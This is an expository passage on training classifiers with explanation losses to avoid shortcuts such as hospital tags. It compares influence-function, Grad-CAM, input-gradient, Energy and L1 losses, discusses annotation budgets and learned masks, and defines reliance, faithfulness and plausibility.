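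Influence functions describe how the fitted weights would change if a training example changed slightly. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, start from the standard formula

influence = H⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂x∂θ,

where L is the task loss, θ the weights and H the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the weights. They replace H⁻¹ with the identity matrix, add up the remaining derivatives over all the weights and multiply by the input gradient. The explanation loss is the square of this product at the features marked as irrelevant. Training must differentiate a third time, and positive and negative terms can cancel in the sum and hide a feature's influence.

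They tested the loss on photographs of dogs and horses, in which the source tag again identified the horses. When they scrambled the tag area of the test images, the original network scored 71%, the network trained with the 2017 loss 81%, and the one trained with the influence loss 84%. When they scrambled everything except that area, the scores were 74%, 65% and 76% respectively. The influence loss made the network better at using the rest of the picture, but the network could still classify from the tag area about as well as the original could. The results were better on photographs of diseased leaves, where accuracy from the background alone fell from 70% to 51%.

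### How to measure the gap

The choice of distance can decide which of two models counts as better. Suppose a radiologist marks both lung pixels of the X-ray as relevant. Model C has attribution scores of 0.10 for the tag, 0.88 for the upper lung, 0.02 for the lower lung and 0 for the corner. Model D's scores, in the same order, are 0.30, 0.35, 0.35 and 0. The table gives seven distances, where abs means absolute value. Smaller is better in every row.

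| Distance | Formula | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty outside the mask | Σ (1 − mᵢ) × aᵢ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Absolute penalty outside the mask | Σ (1 − mᵢ) × abs(aᵢ) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Mean absolute error | average of abs(aᵢ − mᵢ) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Share of attribution outside the box | 1 − Σ mᵢaᵢ / Σ aᵢ | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| KL divergence | Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ/aᵢ), with p = m/Σm | 1.33 | 0.36 |
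| Cosine distance | 1 − Σ aᵢmᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σmᵢ²) | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Ranking loss | Σ max(0, aⱼ − aᵢ) over pairs of a marked pixel i and an unmarked pixel j | 0.08 | 0 |

Model C ranks better on the share of attribution outside the box, since it gives the tag little weight. Model D ranks better on KL divergence, which heavily penalises any marked pixel with a score near 0, such as model C's lower lung. Which ranking is right depends on what the radiologist meant. If the disease could be anywhere in the marked area, it is harmless for model C to concentrate on the upper lung, but if both pixels show part of the disease, model C is failing to use evidence.

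The distances also differ in how they guide training. A squared penalty acts mainly on large scores and has almost no slope near 0, so small scores tend to remain, whereas an absolute penalty keeps the same slope down to 0. Mean absolute error requires every marked feature to score exactly 1, which few maps achieve. Gao and colleagues list this mismatch between continuous maps and binary masks among the field's main difficulties.

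A loss on the share of attribution inside a box suits rough annotations because it does not require every pixel in the box to matter, but it needs non-negative scores. A ranking loss requires only that marked features score higher than unmarked ones. HINT (human importance-aware network tuning), a method for models that combine images and language, originally used a ranking loss.

None of these seven distances depends on how far a misplaced score lies from the marked region. Hagos and colleagues argue that the penalty should depend on this, because Grad-CAM maps have blurred edges and a model whose attention is moving towards the object should be penalised less. Their loss requires a mask of the object and another of the shortcut. It averages the smallest and largest distances from the object's centre to the pixels where the Grad-CAM map overlaps the shortcut. If the nearest of these pixels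 is 10 pixels away and the farthest is 14, the loss is 12.

This formula uses the positions of the overlapping pixels but not their scores, so it penalizes a faint overlap as much as a strong one. The loss also jumps when a pixel enters or leaves the overlap and is flat in between, so gradient training would need a smooth substitute, which the published formula does not include.

Hagos and colleagues report higher accuracy than the 2017 loss on three data sets: 90.4% against 89.4% on pictures of clothing, 84.3% against 81.0% on small colour photographs, and 93.8% against 85.3% on photographs of trains and zebras. But they describe the squares they added to the two sets of photographs as having random brightness and being placed in random corners. Such squares do not predict the label, so those two tests measure whether a network can learn despite an irrelevant mark, not whether it stops using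 a shortcut.

### The scale problem

Attribution scores have no natural unit, so a penalty on their absolute size can fall without any change in which features matter most. In the four-pixel model, the input gradients of the score are 4 for the tag and 2 for the corner, so the squared penalty outside the lung is 16 + 4 = 20. Dividing the whole score by 10 divides every gradient by 10, and the penalty drops to 0.2. The tag still has four times the influence of a lung pixel of equal brightness. Covering the tag still flips the prediction, since the score goes from 0.27 to −0.13 instead of from 2.7 to −1.3.

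The task loss counteracts this flattening. The probability of pneumonia falls from 0.94 to 0.57, so if pneumonia is the correct label, the cross-entropy rises from 0.07 to 0.57. With a large λ, the total loss still falls, because the reduction in the attribution penalty outweighs this increase. In the extreme case, the model gives the same output for every input and its attributions are all 0. Rieger and colleagues observed this with expected gradients on the coloured digits. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 10%, which is no better than guessing, and only when the penalty had forced the network to a constant prediction.

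One remedy is to normalise the map before measuring the distance. Erion and colleagues divide each image's scores by their standard deviation, because otherwise the network could make the penalty arbitrarily small by scaling the scores down. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the cosine distance or the share inside a box. The same is true of the KL divergence only if the scores are first divided by their total so that they add up to 1, as those of models C and D do. However, normalisation removes information about how strongly the output depends on the input overall, and the division becomes unstable when every score is close to 0.

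Even the same loss can therefore need very different values of λ on different data. When Shao and colleagues penalised every feature equally, they used a λ of 100 million on handwritten digits and one billionth on the 5 × 5 colour images.

### Attribution priors that need no label for each example

Erion and colleagues fitted expected gradients to three priors. These priors state how the scores of different features should relate to each other, rather than marking particular features in each example, so they apply to every example without further labels.

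For images, the pixel prior penalises differences between neighbouring scores:

Σ abs(aᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − aᵢ,ⱼ) + abs(aᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − aᵢ,ⱼ),

where i and j are a pixel's row and column. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, this more than doubled accuracy on very noisy test images. Accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. Milder settings that cost at most one percentage point gave a modest gain in robustness.

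For gene data, the graph prior is

Σ Wᵢⱼ × (āᵢ − āⱼ)²,

where āᵢ is the average absolute score of gene i over all the patients, and Wᵢⱼ is larger for genes that are known to interact more closely. The task was to predict how the leukaemia cells of 218 patients would respond to 145 drugs. The prior improved predictions for new patients significantly. With a randomly rewired gene graph the improvement disappeared, which is good evidence that the biological knowledge produced it. The same penalty on plain input gradients did not help significantly either, so the choice of attribution mattered as well.

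The third prior rewards a high Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, so that a few features receive most of the attribution. Its formula divides by the total attribution, so it doesn't depend on scale. Erion and colleagues trained networks on only 100 people from a health survey to predict who would be alive ten years later. Across 200 random samples, networks trained with this prior predicted more accurately and used fewer features than those trained with penalties on the weights or on the gradients.

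Priors of this kind reduce the need for annotation, but they cannot identify a shortcut. An attribution map that is smooth or concentrated on a few features may still be centred on the hospital tag.

### A comparison of six methods

*Right for the Right Reasons* and its successors used different networks, data and settings, so their published results say little about which choices work best. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues addressed this in 2022 in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*. They ran five explanation losses and one alternative on the same networks. (Their abbreviation IG stands for input gradients, not integrated gradients.)

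Three of the losses apply the same squared penalty to attribution on a marked shortcut, using input gradients, Grad-CAM or influence functions to compute the attribution. The fourth is CDEP, and the fifth is HINT, which here uses a squared error between the Grad-CAM map and a mask of the relevant object instead of its original ranking loss. The alternative has no explanation loss and instead adds counterexamples, which are copies of the training images with the shortcut scrambled.

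The three datasets were Decoy MNIST, pictures of clothing with the same kind of grey squares, and the skin photographs with coloured patches. The skin test set contains no patches. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, along with λ and the training time for the digits.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Skin | λ | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 | – | 96 |
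| Input gradients (2017 loss) | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 | 10 | 492 |
| Grad-CAM | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 | 1 | 291 |
| Influence functions | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 | 100,000 | 1,009 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 | 1,000,000 | 451 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 | 1,000 | 286 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 | – | 178 |

Ordinary training without the squares reached 98.8% accuracy on the digits and 89.1% on the clothing. All six methods came close to this baseline on the digits, but only input gradients, influence functions and counterexamples did so on the clothing, where HINT did not improve accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewarding attention to the object is not enough to stop a network from also using the square. No method improved accuracy on the skin photographs.

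The influence loss took twice as long as the 2017 loss, whereas Shao and colleagues had measured a smaller difference, nine minutes against seven. Training with the influence loss, as with some of the other methods, sometimes collapsed to guessing, and the team had to cap its explanation loss.

A second measure, the wrong-reason score, is the percentage of the shortcut's area that an attribution map highlights. Friedrich and colleagues set negative attribution scores to 0, rescale the rest to between 0 and 1, and count the pixels above a threshold based on the average score. On the digits, the 2017 loss reduced the wrong-reason score from 23.1 to 0 when they measured it with input gradients, but only from 59.8 to 32.1 with LIME. With HINT, the score on the digits rose from 38.7 to 46.8, even though they measured it with Grad-CAM, the attribution that HINT fits. On the skin photographs, the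 Grad-CAM loss reduced the Grad-CAM score from 35.2 to 0.9, but accuracy stayed at 88.4%, which gives no evidence that the predictions improved.

They also varied the quality of the annotations. Incomplete masks covered half of the square (for HINT, half of the object), and arbitrary masks marked a region that contained neither the square nor the object. The table shows the change in accuracy on the clothing, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training.

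| Method | Arbitrary masks | Incomplete masks | Correct masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | +1.4 | +24.2 | +31.1 |
| Grad-CAM | +7.9 | +12.4 | +20.3 |
| Influence functions | −37.3 | +16.0 | +29.3 |
| CDEP | +12.2 | +16.8 | +18.4 |
| HINT | −3.2 | +21.0 | −0.1 |
| Counterexamples | −1.2 | +3.4 | +29.4 |

Friedrich and colleagues describe incomplete masks as nearly as good as correct ones. That holds for most methods on the digits, but on the clothing most methods lost a good part of their gain. Counterexamples lost the most, because half of the square remained visible in the added copies. Oddly, HINT worked far better when the mask covered half of the object than when it covered all of it.

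Arbitrary masks should not affect performance, and with the 2017 loss they changed it little. With the influence loss, performance collapsed. On the digits, CDEP improved performance by 17.8 points with arbitrary masks and 18.2 with correct ones, so most of its improvement there cannot have come from information about where the shortcut was.

The final experiment limited the number of training images that had a mask. Accuracy rose with the number of masks for every method, and a small fraction of the full set was usually enough. The 2017 loss needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the squares, while counterexamples needed considerably more.

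## How many explanation labels are needed and where they come from

When researchers add a shortcut to the data themselves, nobody has to annotate it by hand. The program that draws the grey squares on Decoy MNIST also determines where they are, so it can generate the annotation masks. Friedrich and colleagues found that a few dozen such masks were enough for the 2017 loss. For real scans, photographs and texts, a person usually has to make each annotation.

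### What an annotation costs

Explanation labels take more work than class labels because the annotator has to judge each feature instead of judging the whole example once. A 224 × 224-pixel photograph has one class but 50,176 pixels to mark. A bounding box reduces the work to choosing two corners, but it includes some background. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) used boxes to save this work in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*. Even boxes are expensive when only an expert can draw them, as on a medical scan.

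Text takes less work to annotate. Joshi and colleagues timed crowd workers on 200 short film reviews. The workers took an average of 141 seconds to choose a label, 110 seconds to highlight the words supporting a given label, and 263 seconds to do both. Adding a rationale therefore almost doubles the time needed to label a new review, which agrees with the timings of Zaidan and colleagues. But adding a rationale to a review that already has a label takes less time than labelling another review.

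Published experiments have used very different numbers of annotations. Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 for their colour images, or 50 when every minibatch contained some. Baniecki and colleagues fine-tuned on 668 annotated X-rays. Rao and colleagues used as few as 25 annotated photographs. The largest collection described below has masks for 52,521 images.

### Why a penalty on a few examples may not spread

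An explanation loss directly affects only the attribution maps of the annotated examples. A flexible network could reduce its gradients on the hospital tag in 20 annotated X-rays and keep using the tag in all the others.

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, analysed when this can happen. They treat an annotation as a constraint on the attribution map and measure how far a model violates it. If k random examples have annotations, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

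average violation on new data ≤ average violation on the k examples + 2R + √(ln(4/δ) / 2k).

If violations range from 0 to 1 and the probability is 95%, the last term is 0.33 with 20 annotations and 0.05 with 1,000. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available models' violation scores can match random noise on k examples. R can be large for a flexible network, in which case the formula gives no guarantee about new data.

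A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so one correct annotation of the gradient settles it everywhere. For this case Pukdee and colleagues also calculated how many class labels the constraint can save. Suppose that the d inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the annotation fixes the direction of the gradient to within an angle τ. The part of the error bound that depends on the model's complexity then shrinks by the factor

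p × sin τ + (1 − p)/2, with p = erf(√d × sin τ / √2),

where erf is the standard error function. With 100 inputs and an angle of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), the factor is 0.21. The complexity term falls with the square root of the number of class labels, so it reaches the same size with about 22 times fewer labels. This is a statement about an upper limit on the error, and the actual saving may be smaller or larger.

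The condition is much harder to meet in a neural network. For a network with one hidden layer of m units and output weights whose absolute values sum to at most B, the bound improves only if the gradient is within 2B/(3m) of the correct one at almost every input. With 100 hidden units, this tolerance is less than 1% of B, the largest gradient such a network can have. Annotators cannot supply gradients that precise, and a mask of relevant pixels does not contain gradient values.

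Pukdee and colleagues also tested whether gradient constraints at some points carry over to others in practice. They trained small networks to imitate a target network, gave them the target's exact gradient at 20 points, and compared gradients at new points. Networks trained with the usual penalty did not match the target's gradients well at the new points. Their alternative method trains two models in turn. A teacher fits the constraints while staying close to the current model's predictions on 1,000 unlabelled inputs, and a student then learns from the class labels and the teacher's predictions. The student's gradients at new points were closer to the target's. The student also predicted more accurately when class labels were scarce, but with enough labels it did no better than self-training, a standard method in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled data.

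The theory also accounts for wrong annotations. A constraint narrows the choice of models, which helps when there are few class labels, but a constraint that is wrong and too strict can exclude the best model.

### Few boxes and loose boxes in photographs

Rao and colleagues ran the most thorough study of cheap annotations for images. They used PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two standard collections of everyday photographs that can each contain several kinds of object. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet. To save time, they fitted the attribution map of only one randomly chosen object class per picture at each step.

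They compared four attributions: input times gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, and the built-in maps of B-cos networks, whose output is by design a sum of contributions from the pixels. They computed integrated gradients with a special network that needs only one backward pass per map. They applied the losses at the input, the last convolutional layer and layers in between.

Of the four losses, three use distances from the previous section:

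- The L1 loss is the mean absolute error between the map and the box.
- The generalised 2017 loss is the squared penalty outside the box.
- The Energy loss rewards a high share of the positive attribution inside the box.
- The per-pixel cross-entropy loss rewards high scores inside the box and ignores everything outside it, so it does nothing directly against a shortcut in the background.

For each combination, they tried three values of λ and kept every model that no other model beat on all three measures. The first measure was F1, which combines the share of predicted objects that are really there with the share of real objects found. The other two were the share of positive attribution inside the box and the overlap between the box and the highlighted area, which both measure how well the map fits the box.

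The Energy loss gave the best combination of F1 and attribution inside the box, and the L1 loss gave the best overlap in nearly all settings. Both results are expected, since the Energy loss trains directly for attribution inside the box and the L1 loss trains the map to fill the box. A more independent test used the exact outlines of objects, which exist for some VOC test pictures and were not used in training. Every model placed a larger share of its attribution inside the box on the object itself with the Energy loss than with the L1 loss.

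Boxes for 1% of the VOC training pictures, or 25 photographs, were enough to change the attribution maps. The share of attribution inside the box rose by up to 23.0 percentage points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. With 10% of the boxes, the results were close to those with all of them. The overlap measure improved much less with 1% of the boxes, rising by 1.4 points while F1 fell by 2.5 points.

Rao and colleagues then enlarged the training boxes by 10, 25 and 50%. Models trained with the L1 loss became steadily worse, while the Energy loss gave almost the same results. This difference follows from the two formulas. For example, if an object covers 100 pixels and the map scores 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, both losses are at their best when the box fits exactly. If the box grows to 150 pixels, the L1 loss treats the 50 extra pixels as errors and pushes the network to highlight background.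 The Energy loss does not change, because all of the attribution is still inside the box.

This tolerance has a limit, because the Energy loss cannot discourage a model from using a shortcut that falls inside a loose box. Rao and colleagues also tested only oversized boxes. A box that cuts off part of the object would push attribution away from relevant pixels under either loss.

The box measures assess plausibility, which is how well the fitted map agrees with the annotation. On ordinary test photographs, closer agreement usually came with a lower F1, although some networks improved on both. Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100 to test whether a few boxes can reduce reliance on a shortcut. In its training pictures, land birds always appear on land and water birds on water, but in the test pictures each kind is equally likely to appear on either. They used boxes for 1% of the training pictures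 and averaged four runs. In a second task, the network had to recognise the background instead of the bird, and the annotation marked everything outside the box. The table gives accuracy in per cent for B-cos networks.

| Training | Birds, worst group | Birds, overall | Background, worst group | Background, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.4 | 68.7 | 56.6 | 80.1 |
| Energy loss | 56.1 | 71.2 | 62.8 | 83.6 |
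| L1 loss | 51.1 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 82.2 |

The same training pictures fit both tasks, so the opposite annotations pushed the network in opposite directions, as intended, but the effect on accuracy was modest. The worst group in the bird task, water birds on land, reached 56.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Fitting input-level maps takes a lot of computation. Rao and colleagues made training of a B-cos network 1.7 times as fast by applying the loss at a middle layer instead of at the input, and the input-level maps improved about as much.

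### Annotation budgets for text

Joshi and colleagues trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and varied the share of training examples that had rationales. The training set has about 6,900 short reviews, so 5% is roughly 350. They fitted the model's input times gradient attributions to the rationales using the mean absolute error, then tested the model on reviews from the same source, on Amazon and Yelp reviews, and on long film reviews.

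They also compared ways to choose which reviews to annotate, using a model trained without rationales. One strategy picks the reviews where that model gives the correct label the lowest probability. Another picks the reviews where the model's highest attribution scores are lowest, so that no word stands out. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Share annotated | Choice of reviews | Same source | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
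|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| 5% | Random | 94.4 | 91.6 | 93.4 | 92.4 |
| 5% | Lowest attribution scores | 93.9 | 92.4 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| 15% | Random | 94.5 | 90.1 | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| 15% | Lowest attribution scores | 94.3 | 91.2 | 94.0 | 95.3 |
| 50% | Random | 93.5 | 90.3 | 91.9 | 89.8 |
| 50% | Lowest attribution scores | 93.2 | 90.6 | 92.7 | 93.5 |
| 50% | Lowest probability | 87.1 | 78.8 | 77.7 | 76.7 |
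| All | – | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |

Annotating 5% of the examples with rationales often worked better than annotating 15% or 50%, which Joshi and colleagues call counterintuitive. Part of this may be chance, since on long film reviews the accuracy of the model without rationales had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across runs. On template sentences that test single linguistic abilities, only the full set of rationales helped.

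Choosing examples well can make a small number of labels more useful. The interactive loop of Schramowski and colleagues uses the same idea, with the model selecting the examples and a person judging the explanations. A bad selection rule can do harm, as the row for the lowest probability shows. A rule that selects the examples the model is least sure about can also miss shortcuts. A model that has learned to read the hospital tag will be confident about most of its training images, so the rule would pass over the images where the shortcut works best.

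Joshi and colleagues then asked whether annotators should spend their time on rationales or on more class labels. They started from 1,000 labelled reviews and used the measured times to calculate how many annotations of each kind could be made in a given period. On average, half an hour of highlighting, enough for 16 reviews, gave about the same accuracy as 24 hours of labelling, enough for 615 new reviews. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of rationales, because adding small numbers of new labels slightly lowered accuracy. Joshi and colleagues suspect that the new annotators judged reviews differently from the original annotators.

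With 48 hours of annotation, new class labels did better than rationales. In one test, which used film reviews that people had edited to reverse their meaning, the model was right about both versions 71.8% of the time without further annotation, 73.4% with rationales, 77.1% with new labels and 78.7% with new reviews that had both labels and rationales. However, the results for 24 and 48 hours of highlighting are identical, and 48 hours would have been enough to highlight 1,556 reviews, but only 1,000 were available.

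### Word lists, keyword rules and formulas

A rule can mark features in every example at once. Joshi and colleagues merged two dictionaries of emotional words into a list of about 170,000 entries and marked those words as important wherever they occurred. The list covered 93% of the training reviews. On reviews from other sources, training with the list worked about as well as training with individual rationales. On long film reviews, for example, accuracy was 95.8% with the list and 95.5% with the rationales. They suggest that a general list contains knowledge useful for any kind of review, while individual rationales are specific to one data set. On the template sentences, though, only one of the models trained with the list did better than its ordinarily trained counterpart.

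Here the people who compiled the dictionaries do the annotator's job. Because the list ignores context, "good" gets the same mark on its own as it does in "not good", and "not" may get no mark.

Other lists mark a known shortcut. Hate speech detectors tend to react to any word that names a group, such as "Muslim" or "gay", so researchers list these words and mark them as unimportant. To measure bias, Joshi and colleagues calculated the share of harmless posts mentioning each group that the model wrongly flagged, compared it with the share for all harmless posts, and added up the differences. On posts from the same forum, ordinary training gave a total of 1.11. Using the list raised the total to between 1.39 and 2.18 with four of the five distances they tried. The fifth, a ranking loss, lowered it to 0.56.

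This is probably because the list marks every word not on it as important. Mean squared error and similar distances then push up the scores of all these words, including "the" and "and", whereas the ranking loss only requires them to score higher than the group names. Whoever wrote the list knew which words to ignore, but nobody had checked whether all the others were important.

Pukdee and colleagues used rules that took even less effort to produce, such as a check for the word "delicious", which suggests a positive restaurant review. They took the approximate gradient of one such rule as the explanation for 150 examples. Although each rule covered only two features, their teacher-and-student method was more accurate than the alternatives on YouTube comments and Yelp reviews for most numbers of class labels. The alternatives included the usual penalty with the same rules, so part of the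 advantage came from how the method uses unlabelled data.

In some engineering problems, explanation labels can come from a formula instead of an annotator. For example, textbook theory gives the stress around the tip of a crack in an elastic sheet as inversely proportional to the square root of the distance from the tip. A program could turn this into a map of where a crack detector should look. The map would depend on the formula's assumptions, including that the material stays elastic. Real metal deforms permanently close to the tip, so the formula is least accurate where the map would score highest.

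### One human judgement for many images

A person can judge a pattern that the network has learned instead of marking pixels. Singla and Feizi (2021) used this idea in *Salient ImageNet* to produce masks for 52,521 images in 232 ImageNet classes. They started from a trained network's neural features, which are numbers near its output that each respond to some visual pattern. For each class, they kept the five features with the highest average contribution to the class score, calculated by multiplying a feature's average activity on the class by its weight for that class. This gave 1,160 pairs of a class and a feature.

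In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), crowd workers judged these pairs using two panels. One panel described the class with names, a definition and three pictures. The other showed the five images that activated the feature most, along with heatmaps and altered versions that exaggerated the feature. Five workers decided whether the pattern was part of the main object, part of the background or a separate object. The feature counted as core if at least three chose the main object, and as spurious if at least three chose either of the other options.

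For each pair, Singla and Feizi then took the 65 images of the class in which the feature was most active and used its activation map as a soft mask. Five workers judged each of the 1,160 pairs, making 5,800 decisions, or about one for every nine images. Applying the judgements of a pair to all 65 images only works if the feature responds to the same thing in each. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) describes a second crowd study, which confirmed that the maps mark the same pattern across the top 5% of images in a class.

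People still decide what is relevant, but they choose only from one network's five strongest features. A shortcut outside those five gets no mask, even if another network depends on it. One wrong vote also affects up to 65 images in the same way, whereas annotators who mark each image separately make scattered mistakes.

### Attribution maps from other models

The next two methods remove the human judgement altogether. In *IMPACTX*, a method from Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACTX*, the annotation is an attribution map of a network trained earlier on the same task. The method has two stages:

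1. Train an ordinary classifier and explain its score for the correct class of every training image with SHAP. This technique estimates a feature's contribution by hiding many combinations of features.
2. Freeze the part of the classifier that extracts features, and add a second network that compresses the image into a short code and decodes the code into a copy of the SHAP map. A new final layer predicts the class from the frozen features and the code.

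The loss is cross-entropy plus λ times the squared difference between the decoded map and the SHAP map. The second term fits a decoder's output, rather than the new classifier's attribution map, to the SHAP map, so this is not strictly an explanation loss.

Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three networks and three sets of small photographs. The largest gain was from 91.1% to 95.8%, with MobileNet on the STL-10 images, and the smallest was from 98.8% to 99.0%. But the comparison model had no second network, and Apicella and colleagues did not report a version with the second network but without the maps, so the gains may come partly from the added capacity.

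A teacher's map shows which features the teacher used, whether or not they were the right ones. If the teacher relies on the hospital tag, its SHAP map will highlight the tag, and the second network will learn to rely on it too. The tests could not reveal this error because they used ordinary held-out images, in which the shortcut would still work.

A larger model with broader knowledge might make a better annotator. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) tested this for messages to a voice assistant or a bank, which a small language model, RoBERTa, must sort into 64 to 150 kinds of request. The word scores came from a large language model, Llama-3-8B. A program hid random words of a message, recorded how probable the large model found the correct label each time, and fitted a linear model:

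α = the scores that minimise Σ (zᵢ − α·mᵢ)² + λ × Σ αⱼ².

Here mᵢ shows which words remained visible in trial i, zᵢ rises with the probability of the correct label, and λ keeps the scores small. RoBERTa then learned to match these scores with its own integrated gradients.

A small model trained on scores of this kind may confuse similar classes. For example, when LIME explained the large model's answers, the words "set" and "alarm" scored high for requests to set an alarm, but requests to check an alarm also contain "alarm". The new method, CAP, tries to reduce this error by listing all possible labels in the prompt, so that the large model has to tell them apart. The hybrid version combines CAP, LIME and the integrated gradients of an earlier RoBERTa.

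With five training examples per class, the hybrid raised accuracy from 75.6% to 79.1% on one data set, from 74.0% to 78.6% on the second and from 88.0% to 89.7% on the third. Most of these gains did not require the large model, since RoBERTa's own earlier integrated gradients, which contain no outside knowledge, gave 77.0%, 79.1% and 89.6% when used alone. With the full training data for the banking messages, accuracy rose only from 92.6% to 93.5%.

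The gain was much larger on messages altered to contain keywords of a wrong class, where accuracy rose from 70.3% to 85.0%. However, the keywords came from CAP, so the test favours a model trained on CAP's scores. A test with keywords from another source would be better evidence of robustness.

### Masks learned together with the classifier

General segmentation models can outline objects in any photograph without further training, but *From Attribution to Action* provides evidence that using their masks in place of human ones can do harm. The best-known of these models, SAM (Segment Anything Model), has no information about which object the task is about, so in a photograph of dogs it may outline mainly the surroundings.

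The same work proposes ALIGN, which trains its own mask generator along with the classifier. For an image x with mask M, the generator tries to bring the following difference close to 1:

probability of the correct class from the part inside M − probability from the part outside M.

Two further penalties keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier learns from cross-entropy, from a loss that brings its Grad-CAM map closer to the mask, and from a term that encourages consistent maps for blended images. Only the classifier trains in the first phase. After that, the two networks alternate, and each is held fixed while the other trains.

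The experiments used VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources with the same five classes. The table compares percentage accuracy when only the masks change. In one version, the "mask" is the brightness of each pixel.

| Masks | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61 | 80.31 | 99.95 | 81.76 |
| SAM | 85.51 | 77.66 | 99.80 | 79.70 |
| Pixel brightness | 86.90 | 78.79 | 99.86 | 80.13 |
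| ALIGN | 86.91 | 80.23 | 99.98 | 82.54 |

In *From Attribution to Action*, training with SAM masks gave lower accuracy than training without an explanation loss on all four sources, by 2.7 points on LabelMe, although the paper describes external masks as an improvement. The SAM masks also did worse than pixel brightness, which contains no information about objects. ALIGN's masks avoided most of this harm, but the gain over using no masks was at most 1.3 points.

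The accompanying theory distinguishes two kinds of mask error. A mask that includes background lets the model rely on features that may change in new data. A mask that omits an informative part of the object raises the lowest error the model can reach, even on familiar data. SAM masks and hurried human outlines can have both faults in the same picture.

ALIGN's generator uses the classifier's own confidence in place of an annotator, which is a weak safeguard against shortcuts. If the classifier recognises water birds by the water during the first phase, the mask that best preserves its confidence will contain water, and the explanation loss will then reinforce the mistake. Keeping masks small doesn't prevent this when the shortcut is also small, such as a hospital tag.

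When the model trained on one VLCS source and classified pictures from another, ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in eight of the twelve pairings, but it did worse than ordinary training in the other four. The largest drop in accuracy came after training on SUN09 and testing on Caltech101, where accuracy was 65.8% with ALIGN and 73.4% with ordinary training.

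## The argument that fitting attributions changes reasoning

Whatever the source of the annotations, researchers hope that an explanation loss will correct a model's reasoning. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found no standard definition of a model's reasoning process, and the word can mean at least three things:

- the inputs on which the model's output depends
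- the internal computation that turns those inputs into an output
- the reasons that a model, usually a language model, states for its answer.

The internal computation can change while the dependence on the inputs stays the same. Model B from the earlier worked example has the logit 3 × x1. One network could compute this directly. Another could compute x1 + 2 × x2 in an early layer, then subtract 2 × x2 and add 2 × x1 in a later layer. Both networks give the same output for every input, so neither relies on the shortcut x2, although the second still processes it.

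The usual evidence for explanation losses is attribution maps and accuracy on altered data. This evidence mainly shows which inputs the output depends on and reveals little about the internal computation. Most of the models are also classifiers, which do not state reasons. The claim that an explanation loss changes a model's reasoning is therefore best read as a claim about which inputs the model uses.

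### Reliance, faithfulness, plausibility and out-of-distribution accuracy

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give reliance an exact definition:

reliance on a feature = average loss with the feature scrambled / ordinary average loss.

Scrambling a feature replaces its value in each example with the value from another random example. The feature keeps its usual range of values but no longer carries information about the label. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss.

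Suppose half the training points in the worked example are (1, 1) in the positive class and half are (−1, −1) in the negative class. The three models below all have an ordinary loss of 0.049, but they rely on the two features very differently.

| Logit | Reliance on x1 | Reliance on the shortcut x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + 2 × x2 (model A) | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| 3 × x1 (model B) | 31.9 | 1 |
| 3 × x2 | 1 | 31.9 |

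Fisher and colleagues define a Rashomon set as all the models in a class whose loss is within a chosen margin of a reference model's. The name comes from a film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. All three models in the table belong to the same Rashomon set.

Retraining without a feature does not measure how much the original model relies on it. If someone removed x2 from the data, training could find a model that uses x1 and has the same low loss. This might suggest that x2 was unimportant, even though model A relies on it heavily.

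Faithfulness is the agreement between an attribution map and the model's actual reliance. Ying and colleagues measure it with two standard differences, where p is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction:

comprehensiveness = p for the full input − p without the top-scoring features,

sufficiency = p for the full input − p with only the top-scoring features.

A faithful map has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Each measure is averaged over the top 10, 25 and 50% of features. On the four-pixel X-ray, the top 25% is one pixel. The table compares two maps, with black covering the hidden pixels.

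| Top-scoring pixel in the map | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital tag | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Upper lung | 0.04 | 0.75 |

The map that highlights the tag is the faithful one, but a radiologist would find the other map more convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is. Studies of explanation losses usually measure plausibility as agreement with the annotation. For example, Ying and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the map and the annotation rank the features in the same order.

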